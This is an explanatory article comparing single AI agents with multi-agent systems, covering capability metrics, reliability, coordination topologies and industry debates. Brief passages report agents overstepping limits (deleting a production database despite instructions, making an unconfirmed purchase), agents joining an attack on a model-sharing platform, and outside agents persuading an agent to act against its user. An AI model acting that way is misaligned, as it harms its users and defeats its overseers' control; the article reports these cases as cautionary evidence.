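# Coordination, Trust and Control in Groups of AI Agents, Compared with the Capability of a Single Agent

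## What an AI agent is and what single-agent capability measures

An AI agent is a large language model that repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts through a tool and observes the result. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in response to text. On its own, the model can explain how to move a dental appointment, but to move one it needs other software, which engineers call the harness. The harness gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds the results back. It also manages the agent's memory, its permissions and any checks on what it does.

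*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes organisations that already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code. These agents are beginning to interact with other agents, some of which belong to strangers. An agent's skill at a task does not determine whether several agents' actions fit together (coordination), whether one party relies on another's work without checking it (trust), or whether responsible people can direct and stop the whole group (control). Most evaluations of agents have instead measured capability, which is what an agent can achieve on a task.

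### One task in three turns

Suppose a woman asks an agent to move her Thursday dental appointment to a time next week when she is free. The harness sends the model her request and a list of the tools it may use.

In the first turn, the model writes a short plan that starts with finding her free hours, and it requests next week's entries from her calendar. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the task record, which now shows that she is free on Tuesday afternoon and Wednesday morning. In the second turn, the model works from this longer record and requests the clinic's booking page, which lists openings on Tuesday at 9:00 and Wednesday at 10:30. In the third turn, it requests to move the appointment to Wednesday at 10:30. Because this action alters something outside the conversation, the harness waits for her approval before submitting it. The clinic's site returns a confirmation,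 the model writes her a one-line report, and the loop ends.

The harness, not the model, accessed the calendar and the website. Without the approval rule, the harness would have let the same model change the booking without approval. The loop also mattered, because the third step depended on facts that only the first two could supply. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without such a loop as an agent. They also warn that "planning" describes a pattern in the output and its effects, and implies nothing about human-like understanding.

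Terms for the software around the model differ slightly. Reid and colleagues use "scaffold" only for the part that supplies tools and memory, while Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, uses "harness" for the entire layer between the model and the world. The wider sense is more convenient, since few arguments about agents depend on the difference.

### Where one agent ends and two begin

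*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent system as a set of agents, a shared environment, a communication topology and an orchestration policy. The environment is whatever the agents act on and observe, such as the calendar and the clinic's website. The topology specifies which agents can send messages to which others, and the paper compares four topologies. The orchestration policy is the set of rules that determine how to combine the agents' outputs, whether a lead agent can overrule the others, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop.

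Each agent has a model, a set of possible actions, a memory, and a rule that determines its next action from its history so far. After each action, the environment returns an observation, and the harness adds both to the history. When the history becomes longer than the model can take in, the harness has to cut some of it.

A single-agent system has one agent, and a multi-agent system has two or more. The practical difference is that a single agent works from one record of everything that has happened in the task, while agents in a multi-agent system each have their own record. When one agent needs information from another's record, that information has to be sent in a message, which loses some detail.

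The number of agents in a system depends on how many separate loops and histories it has, not on how many different models it uses. An agent that drafts a letter, criticises the draft and rewrites it is still one agent, because the criticism happens in the same loop with the same history. Kim and colleagues say explicitly that self-reflection is not collaboration. But if the harness starts a second copy of the same model with a clean history and gives it the draft, there are two agents. Reid and colleagues also count every running instance with its own context as an agent, even if all the instances share one design.

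Agents can form a system without sending each other messages. Reid and colleagues require only that one agent can affect what another does or knows, which can happen through a shared file. Two assistants that work for different employees and edit the same calendar are therefore a multi-agent system, though nobody set out to build one. In their consultations with industry, up to mid-2026, this kind of indirect contact was one of the few ways agents within a company interacted. Deliberately connected agents were rare outside programming.

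The borderline case is a helper that an agent calls like a tool. Suppose the appointment agent calls a function that returns a list of openings instead of reading the clinic's page itself. If the function is ordinary code, or a single request to a model with no loop, it is a tool. If it starts another model that browses the site, tries a different page when it reaches a dead end, and writes up the result, the helper meets every condition for being an agent, even though the call looks the same from the caller's side.

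Writers differ on whether an agent that calls a subagent counts as one agent or two. Gu puts calling subagents in the same part of the harness as calling tools, so the whole system looks like one agent with an elaborate harness. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, it is a multi-agent system because it has two reasoning loops. Their definition is more useful for understanding how errors arise, since the subagent's summary can leave out something that the caller never sees. Gu's is adequate for a customer who judges only the finished product.

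A hand-off is a milder case, in which one agent reads a customer's query and passes it, with the full context, to a specialist agent. Strictly, there are two agents, but often only one is active at a time, and Reid and colleagues see little scope for miscommunication between them.

### Success rates and time horizons

The simplest measure of capability is the success rate, the fraction of a set of tasks that an agent completes. It depends on the tasks as much as on the agent. Kim and colleagues found that single agents completed, on average across the models tested, 63% of a set of common office tasks, 57% of a set of planning tasks in the game Minecraft, 35% of a set of entry-level financial analysis tasks and 32% of a set of web searches. None of these figures indicates how well an agent would do on a different set of tasks.

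METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tries to put different tasks on one scale: the time they take people. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. Skilled people first attempt the tasks against the clock. For each AI model, METR then fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve) that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half. If t is the human time for a task, h the horizon and b the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

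P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

which equals one half when t = h. To find the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, set P to 0.8, which gives t = h / 4^(1/b). The answer depends heavily on the steepness. For a horizon of 27 hours and b = 1, the 80% point is just under 7 hours; for b = 0.5 it is about 1.7 hours. (Both values of b are only illustrations.) A headline horizon therefore reveals rather little about the length of task that someone could hand over with confidence.

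The latest figures are in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length by the time human professionals need. These professionals work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. The tasks are self-contained and fully specified to be fair to both people and machines. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Self-contained tasks also leave out most of what makes joint work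 difficult, such as earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, which is reasonable for a measure of what one agent can do alone.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so equal doublings need not be equal amounts of progress. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and supports more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon. The doubling time changed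 by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is harder to tell how much of this applies to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Agents at OpenAI therefore have even odds of success on tasks somewhere near the two-to-four-hour range, far short of 27 hours.

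Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same comparison at 80% success. He estimates that agents reach that rate on real tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The corresponding horizons on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer. These multiples are uncertain because METR did not measure those horizons; Naam extrapolated them from a general capability index. Part of the gap also comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. Naam quotes an estimate that an expert in the particular field might work up to ten times faster than METR's human testers. Dividing the multiples by ten still leaves a factor of three or four.

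The kind of task probably explains some of what remains. Software suits AI agents unusually well, as Reid and colleagues point out, because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, which helps in both training and use. Results are weaker on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capability index.

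### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of attempts on a set of ten tasks. The first always completes nine of the tasks and always fails the tenth, while the second has a 90% chance of completing any task on each attempt. Users of the first agent can learn to do the tenth task themselves, but users of the second can't avoid failures this way because any attempt at any task may fail.

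The measure pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k independent runs of a task, shows the difference. Over eight runs, it is 0.9^8, or 43%, for the second agent, but still 90% for the first when averaged over the ten tasks. On τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents interact with tools and simulated users, Gu notes that agents with strong single-run scores can score far lower on pass^k. This strict measure suits work that an agent repeats all day unsupervised. It matters less where a person can discard a bad attempt and run the task again.

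Consistency of this kind is one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into twelve metrics modelled on safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Its score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on repeated runs of one task. The first agent above scores 1 and the second 0.64. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, by design, because other metrics measure competence. The paper also tests whether an agent still works when a tool times out, or when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The overall reliability score excludes the severity of failures, because an average would hide a single catastrophe in a hundred runs.

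Rabanser and colleagues found that gains in capability over 24 months of releases had brought only small gains in reliability across 15 models and two benchmarks. The paper dates from February 2026, before the strongest current models, so the size of the lag may have changed, but the distinction between capability and reliability still holds.

### A model score is also a harness score

Benchmark tables usually list only models, but an agent's score measures the model and its harness together. Gu cites work on SWE-agent, a harness for programming, in which researchers redesigned the interface between the model and the computer without changing the model. Accuracy on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems from the site GitHub, rose substantially. Similarly, the appointment agent would probably get better results with the same model if its harness returned the clinic's openings as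 a clean list rather than as the raw code of the web page.

Gu compares three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenClaw and his own CheetahClaws) and shows that they handle memory and context differently, in response to the possible objection that most harnesses come down to the same simple loop once the model is fixed. He describes the designs but does not measure how well they perform, so the SWE-agent result is stronger evidence. That result is enough to show that comparing two models means little unless both run in the same harness, and that comparing two ways to organise agents requires matching models, tools and budgets. This holds even if one doubts Gu's larger thesis that progress will depend as much on the system as on the model. Kim and colleagues kept tools, prompts and computing budgets the same across their experiments to make such comparisons meaningful.

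### Coordination, trust and control

Coordination means fitting several agents' actions together to achieve a result. Agents can exchange messages without coordinating, and Kim and colleagues likewise separate communication from coordination. Suppose a couple share one car, and each has a capable appointment agent. Her agent books the dentist for Wednesday at 10:30, and his books an optician on the other side of town for 10:45. Each agent has completed its task and would score full marks on any test of booking appointments. Even if the agents told each other the times, they had no way to decide which booking should be moved.

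Trust is one party's reliance on another's reports or actions without checking each one, and trustworthiness is what justifies that reliance. A highly capable agent is not necessarily trustworthy. Suppose the appointment agent gets 90 bookings in 100 right and reports all 100 as certain. Its owner cannot tell which ten are wrong, so she must either check them all, which removes the benefit of delegating, or miss some appointments. An agent that got only 80 right but flagged the other 20 as doubtful would be easier to rely on. Rabanser and colleagues measure how well an agent's confidence matches its success by calibration (80% confidence should go with 80% success) and discrimination (confidence should be higher on successes than on failures).

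Control is the ability of responsible people to direct, limit, stop and hold to account an agent or a group of agents. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, which made a purchase without the required user confirmation. Both had seemed capable in their makers' internal assessments. A model processes an instruction in its prompt as more text and may not follow it, but it cannot delete anything if the harness withholds permission to delete. Accountability requires more than permissions. Reid and colleagues ask that every agent have an identifiable party who answers for its actions and the guardrails around it, much as a manager answers for a team.

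## How research moved from one agent's skills to groups of agents

Researchers were studying groups of artificial agents decades before anyone built an agent from a language model. They largely assumed each agent was competent and focused on how the agents' actions could fit together. Research on language-model agents started with the skills of a single agent and turned to coordination only when developers tried to have several agents work on the same task.

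### Coordination before language models

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described a way to share out work without a central controller. Its example was a network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. A processor that needs signal data broadcasts an announcement with its position, the conditions for bidding (the bidder must have a sensor and be in the right area) and a deadline. Each sensor station identifies the nearest processor and sends it a bid with the station's position and a list of its sensors. The processor picks bidders that cover its area with a suitable mix of sensors and sends each one a contract. A contractor can split its task and put the parts out to bid, so a machine can manage one contract while being the contractor on another.

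At the end of the 1980s, Durfee, Lesser and Corkill gave mostly practical reasons, in *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, for building a network of problem solvers rather than a single, more powerful one. Sensor data arises in many places, and sending all of it to one machine would take too much bandwidth. A network can keep working when one machine fails, and several specialised programs are easier to build and debug than one enormous program. But coordination, they added, must not use more computing and communication than it saves. Much of the later argument about language-model agents has been over whether they meet this condition.

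In *Commitments and conventions*, a review from the early 1990s, Jennings called coordination one of the central problems of the field. He argued that every method of coordination can be reduced to commitments, which are pledges to do something, and conventions, which are rules for when to reconsider a pledge and what to do then. The couple's two appointment agents, whose bookings both needed the same car on Wednesday morning, had neither. Jennings also used an example from the philosopher John Searle to show that behaviour alone doesn't reveal coordination. Dancers in a performance may make the same movements as strangers in a park running to the same tree in a downpour, but only the dancers are coordinating.

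The agents in this research had little general knowledge by today's standards, but their designers did not consider them simple. Durfee and colleagues contrasted them with networks of simple, tightly connected elements, because each agent could work out at least part of a solution alone. *Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons why ordinary developers never widely adopted multi-agent software. The first is that users could not convey their preferences. A human travel assistant knows that nobody flying from London to Delhi wants a nine-hour stopover in Moscow to save £10, but a program had to be told. The others are that software could not hold a conversation, computers were too weak, and the tools did not suit the way programmers worked. Three of the four obstacles lay in the single agent rather than in coordination. The report promotes the agent platform of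 Fetch.ai, the company that employs most of its authors, though this part is critical of the older field.

### One agent that reasons and acts

Large language models removed the language obstacle almost at once and supplied much of the background knowledge that earlier assistants lacked. The open question in 2022 and 2023 was whether a model could also take actions. ReAct, a method that Gu places at the start of this line of work, has the model alternate between written reasoning and actions, as in the appointment agent's three turns. Other researchers taught models to call tools, or had them criticise a failed attempt in words before trying again.

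Wooldridge and colleagues call AutoGPT, released in 2023, the first platform for language-model agents. It broke a goal into smaller and smaller tasks until it could carry each one out, and it could use the web. Projects like AutoGPT needed little of the older theory, since an agent with a single loop and a single history has no other agent to coordinate with.

### Agents with job titles

Once single agents worked reasonably well, researchers began to see their isolation as the next limit. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a survey, described such agents as unable to collaborate or learn from one another, and quoted Adam Smith on the division of labour. Another survey, *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (2024), listed specialisation among the main advantages of a group.

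Three frameworks from 2023 let agents work together. In CAMEL, one agent plays a user who gives instructions and another plays an assistant who carries them out. AutoGen, from Microsoft, lets developers set up conversations among several agents. MetaGPT imitates a software company, where agents with roles such as product manager, architect and engineer pass documents from one to the next.

A title of this kind is mostly a paragraph in the agent's prompt. Unlike the architect and the engineer in a real company, who have different training and knowledge, two copies of one model have the same training whatever their titles. Dividing the work between them therefore adds little expertise unless the harness gives them different tools or information. It also adds hand-offs, and information can get lost in each one.

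Early on, CAMEL's developers saw agents swap roles by accident, repeat instructions and get stuck in endless exchanges of messages, according to La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* later described an experiment in which agents with the job titles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on coordination than on the work itself. They therefore failed the condition that Durfee and colleagues had set more than thirty years earlier.

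### The older field's complaint

In May 2025, La Malfa and colleagues, several of whom (including Wooldridge) come from the older field of multi-agent systems research, argued that most groups of language models are multi-agent systems in name only. Developers train each model alone to answer users, then tell it in a prompt to cooperate. They often design the environment as though every participant were a language model, and let the agents communicate in free text, which is expensive and ambiguous.

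The agents also usually take turns, or work in parallel without affecting each other, which hides many coordination problems. An agent that works at its own pace may receive new data before it has finished with the last batch, and two agents may try to change the same record at once. La Malfa and colleagues found that only 22 of more than 1,400 papers dealt explicitly with agents acting at their own pace. They also examined over 60 papers that mention "emergent" group behaviour, which the agents do not show on their own, and found that only a few define a clear measure of it. The rest mostly describe striking episodes, and without a measure it is hard to know whether the agents are acting together, like Searle's dancers, or separately, like his strangers in the rain.

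The paper also gives the replies, which are that a fixed workflow or an orchestrator may be enough to coordinate the agents, that most practical uses do not need an open environment, and that better models may fix the problems with memory and invented facts. On emergence, the reply is that biologists also began by watching flocks of birds. The reply about orchestrators is strong where one company runs every agent and can impose an order of work, but much weaker where the agents belong to strangers, because nobody can impose one.

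### Anthropic and Cognition, June 2025

Product developers took up the same question. On 12 June 2025, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post arguing against multi-agent systems. The next day, Anthropic published an account of one it had built into its own product.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that uses subagents to answer research questions. The orchestrator first writes a plan and saves it outside its history, because the harness cuts the history if it exceeds 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, typically three to five at once, each with a clean history and one part of the question. The subagents search independently and return condensed findings. The orchestrator decides whether to order more searches, and a separate agent finally matches the claims in the report to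 their sources.

On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. The orchestrator and the single agent both ran on Claude Opus 4, and the subagents ran on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The orchestrator split the work among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

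Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and its single agents about 4 times as many, so a group costs nearly four times as much to run as one agent. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that groups work mainly because they help to spend enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% gain therefore reflects the combined effect of organisation and extra computing. It is good evidence that the system is useful to someone who can pay for it, but much weaker evidence that several agents outperform one on the same budget.

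Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, recommended that agents share their full histories, because a subagent that sees only its own part of a task can misunderstand it. For example, suppose an orchestrator has to produce a copy of Flappy Bird, a simple game in which a bird flies between green pipes, and assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. Sending both subagents the original request helps only a little, because in real work the request usually follows a long conversation and several earlier steps.

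Even that is not enough if the subagents work at the same time. Both may now understand the game correctly and still draw it in clashing styles, because neither can see what the other is doing. Every action involves small unwritten decisions, which can conflict when agents make them separately. Yan concluded that developers should by default use one agent with one continuous history, and add a second model to compress that history when it gets too long.

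The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest. Anthropic's subagents looked things up, while Yan's built parts that had to fit together. Anthropic had also seen the kind of misunderstanding Yan described. When its subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Such mistakes do less harm in research, where a duplicated search wastes tokens, than in coding, where incompatible pieces have to be rewritten. Anthropic called most coding a poor fit for groups of agents, and Yan approved of the subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, because they answered questions and wrote no code.

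Anthropic and Yan still disagreed about which design should be the default. Anthropic argued that groups become a vital way to improve performance once models are intelligent enough, while Yan wanted to rule out any design in which agents act without each other's context. Neither post settled the question, since Anthropic reported no comparison on coding tasks and Yan reported no measurements. The programmer Willison (2025), until then a sceptic, wrote that Anthropic's account had convinced him. Yan was not persuaded, at least for coding. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up from that September, he compared passing context between agents to a game of telephone.

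### How both companies changed their advice

Anthropic's later guidance, *Building multi-agent systems*, is more cautious. It advises developers to start with one agent, and reports that a group uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. Some teams had spent months building elaborate groups before finding that a better prompt for one agent did as well. The guidance also recommends dividing work by the information it needs rather than by type of job, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. For teams that have already decided they need a group, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) compares five designs and recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents for most uses.

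Cognition has moved the other way. In March, its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) announced that one Devin could divide a large task among several others working in parallel. A month later, Yan wrote in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that groups work when several agents contribute intelligence but only one writes. In his main example, a second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each batch of proposed changes, about 58% of them severe. He still considers free-form swarms, in which agents negotiate among themselves, mostly a distraction.

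The reviewer works best when it has not seen the coding agent's history, which is an exception to Yan's earlier advice to share everything. He says this is because models make worse decisions as their histories grow, and because a reviewer that starts from the code alone will question things the coder accepted from the user's instructions. Anthropic also recommends separate agents for checking. Separation can therefore help a reviewer, even though it harms agents whose decisions have to agree.

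The single-writer rule is also less strict than it sounds. Each managed Devin changes code on its own virtual machine, and the coordinating Devin resolves conflicts afterwards. In practice, both companies now accept parallel work under a manager if the parts are separate enough.

Yan also revised his 2025 forecast that collaboration between agents would improve without separate work as single agents got better at communicating with people. By April 2026, he reported, models had become much better at condensing their information for others. But managing agents still acted as if their subagents had the same information they did, and subagents did not pass discoveries back unless Cognition's engineers did extra work to make them do so. Yan attributed this to models never having been trained in settings where such messages were necessary.

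### Training and safety in 2026

Laboratories have since begun to supply that training. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in October that OpenAI now trains some models among other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach goals together. La Malfa and colleagues had asked for something similar in May 2025, arguing that prompts and assigned roles could not replace practice in cooperation and competition. The critics look right on this point, but their case for the older field's structured languages has less support so far, since Noam Brown, who speaks for OpenAI's work in this area, thought earlier attempts had relied too much on strategies that needed close human guidance.

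Safety researchers also began to shift their attention from single models to interactions between agents. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) argued that many risks come from agents acting together or at cross-purposes, so focusing on single agents leaves gaps in safety and accountability. They also conceded that researchers in their own, older field had failed to make their work known.

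The argument became harder to ignore in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Understanding AI notes that the agents formed teams and divided up the work without being prompted. A test of a single agent working alone could not have revealed this behaviour.

Training agents to cooperate may create a risk. An agent that has learned to help its peers will also meet agents on the open internet that work for someone else, and those agents might persuade it to act against its user.

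## Coordination: when dividing a task among agents helps and when it hurts

Anthropic's comparison of its research system with a single agent could not separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of extra computing. Researchers have since compared groups of agents with single agents on similar budgets. On average, the groups did about as well as single agents or slightly worse. This average is a poor guide to any particular task, though, because it combines large gains on some kinds of work with large losses on others.

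### Four topologies on one task

Suppose an investor asks whether a supermarket chain should buy a smaller rival. The answer depends on what regulators will allow, what the two companies' accounts show, and how well their shops and warehouses would fit together. Kim and colleagues compared four topologies, each with three worker agents, and any of them could be applied to this question.

In the independent topology, the three agents work without exchanging messages. A final step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. If one agent predicts that the regulators will force the sale of 100 shops and another counts the future profits from those same shops, the report will include both claims.

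In the centralised topology, an orchestrator gives the regulators to one agent, the accounts to another and the shops to the third. It reads their findings, can order more work for up to five rounds, and combines the results. The agents exchange messages only with the orchestrator, so only the orchestrator can notice the problem with the 100 shops.

The decentralised topology has no orchestrator. The agents debate for three rounds, reading and challenging each other's answers until they settle on one. Any of them could notice the conflict, but they all have to use tokens to read the others' answers. The hybrid topology keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct messages between agents, so the agent with the accounts can ask its colleague about the forced sale.

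Kim and colleagues define communication as passing messages and coordination as strategically directing the agents' activities. The two are easy to tell apart under an orchestrator, which coordinates by dividing up the question and monitoring progress, while the other agents communicate by returning their findings. In a debate, the same messages serve both purposes. As with the couple's appointments, messages alone are not enough for coordination. The agent with the accounts may acknowledge a report of the forced sale and still leave its profit forecast unchanged.

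In the study by Kim and colleagues, a single agent needed an average of 7.2 turns of reasoning per task, and every type of group needed more. The independent agents needed 11.4 turns between them (an overhead of 58%), the decentralised group 26.1 (263%), the centralised group 27.7 (285%) and the hybrid group 44.3 (515%). These overheads count extra turns, not messages or money.

### The information argument for a single agent

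*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, April 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect that dividing a task will not help. Let Y be the correct answer and C the full context, meaning everything a single agent would have in its history, including its reasoning so far. In a group, the agent that writes the final answer sees M, the messages from the other agents, instead of C.

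The argument starts from the fact that the agents compute their messages from the context, so M = g(C), where g may involve some randomness. Anything M reveals about the answer must therefore have come from C. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

where I(Y;C), the mutual information, measures how much someone's uncertainty about Y falls when they learn C. Processing can preserve information about the answer or lose it, but cannot create it. The two sides are equal only if the messages keep everything in the context that bears on the answer.

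The last step goes from information to mistakes. An agent that holds C can imitate any method of answering from M, because it can write the same messages to itself and then apply the method. Its lowest achievable error rate therefore cannot be higher:

P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M)

Suppose a subagent reads a 200-page company report and tells the orchestrator that profits rose by 4%, but leaves out a footnote explaining that the rise came from the one-off sale of a warehouse. The orchestrator cannot recover the footnote from the message. A single agent that had read the whole report could have written the same summary and would still have the footnote.

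The theorem is correct, but it compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, and real models achieve neither. Applying it to them requires assuming that the single agent and the group can do the same amount of thinking, that the single agent can keep track of a long context, and that the messages contain only information already in C. Each assumption can fail, and there is some evidence on all three.

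### Equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that require a chain of facts, such as which museum holds a certain painting, who designed that museum, and where the architect was born. They ran four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on two question sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. The budget was a cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. A single agent had the same budget as a whole group, whose agents shared it. They tested five group designs, including a debate and a sequential design in which each agent completes one step and passes its notes to the next.

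With a cap of 1,000 tokens, single agents answered 41.8% of questions correctly, averaged over models and datasets, and the best group design, debate, answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, single agents answered 42.6% correctly and the best group answered 42.3%. Groups were well ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for either single agents or groups to do any useful reasoning.

The groups probably caught up at high budgets because they used more of the tokens they were allowed. On FRAMES, with a 10,000-token cap, a single agent running Qwen3-30B used about 1,300 tokens on average, while a debate used about 4,100. At high budgets, single agents tied with groups and used fewer tokens, so the claim in the paper's title that single agents outperform groups is too strong there.

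The one consistent exception is MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where debate beat the plain single agent at every budget, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Much of this gap seems to come from the single agent thinking too little. When Tran and Kiela added a prompt telling it to weigh several interpretations of the question first, the single agent reached 45.5%.

In the logs for 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential group got wrong, while the reverse happened on 72. The group's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. This sometimes led the group to an answer that the single agent had missed, but more often led it away from the question. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the right answer appeared in the group's reasoning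 but not in its final answer, which is a kind of loss the theorem allows for.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) examined how nine studies, including those by Tran and Kiela and by Kim and colleagues, handled budgets. Many researchers compare a group of agents with a single pass by one model, even though five agents make at least five calls to the model. A model working alone also does better if it answers the same question five times and takes a majority vote than if it answers once. In a study by Choi and colleagues, a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, above the 67.0% for a single pass but below the 74.7% for a vote over five separate answers.

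Across the audit, groups beat a single pass in 123 of the comparisons that also included a vote, but in 53 of those they had no advantage over the vote. Against votes or matched budgets, groups were 4.2 percentage points behind on average. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average describes this collection and not the whole field.

The audit also shows that Tran and Kiela's own margin is small. In the results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi took from their paper, groups trailed single agents by 0.7 points on average. Excluding the sequential design, which the audit treats as one agent thinking for longer, puts groups ahead by 0.2 points. Both averages include the 100-token budget, which favours groups. Even so, the experiment gives much stronger support to the claim that groups have no general advantage than to the claim that single agents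 have one.

### Long contexts

Tran and Kiela cite research showing that models overlook facts in the middle of a long text and become less reliable as the text grows. A single agent with this weakness in effect works from a degraded context, and the theorem does not establish whether this is better or worse than working from a set of well-written messages. A subagent with a short, clean history might therefore find information that a single agent would miss.

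To test this, Tran and Kiela corrupted Qwen3-30B's reasoning before it answered. The single agent stayed ahead of the sequential group when they blanked out or randomly replaced 30% of the reasoning, but the group was ahead at 70%. Neither deleting words nor inserting irrelevant sentences produced a lasting reversal.

Tran and Kiela's test has limited relevance to long documents because they corrupted text that the model had just written, not a long input that it had to read. Of their four kinds of damage, adding irrelevant sentences is probably most like an overlong context, and there the single agent kept its lead throughout. The experiment shows that a group can be more robust when reasoning is badly garbled. Groups could plausibly help with very long inputs too, but showing that would require other evidence.

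### New information

The third assumption fails when agents consult different sources. If a subagent's search finds a document that the single agent would not have opened, the messages contain information that was not in C, and the theorem does not apply. Tran and Kiela's agents had no tools, so their experiment could not test this case. A single agent could have run the same search, but it might have run out of time or tokens first.

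Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states the condition more generally. If X₁ to X_K are the pieces of evidence that only one agent each can see, communication can add information only if

I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) > 0

which means that the private pieces, taken together, reveal something about the answer beyond what all the agents already know. Giving the same prompt to five agents with different job titles does not meet this condition. Any improvement must then come from extra computing, which the agents could also have spent separately.

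An experiment in the same paper shows that meeting the condition is not enough either. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate. Six more facts favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of those six. The agents were right 7.7% of the time when they voted without talking and 18.2% when they debated, while guessing would have been right 25% of the time. One agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens as the debate.

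The debaters had mostly failed to share what they knew, although the task required them to pool their evidence. Every agent mentioned all its private facts in only 6% of cases. The debaters even did better, at 24.8%, when the experiment replaced their colleagues' messages with messages about unrelated cases. Larger models might do much better, so the exact figures should not carry much weight, but the experiment clearly shows that agents can exchange thousands of words without coordinating.

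It also suggests that developers should not split up information that one agent could hold. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes such a split for a simulated Mars rover, with separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. A single model that received the whole scenario was much faster and used far fewer tokens. It also made slightly better decisions, though that difference was not statistically significant.

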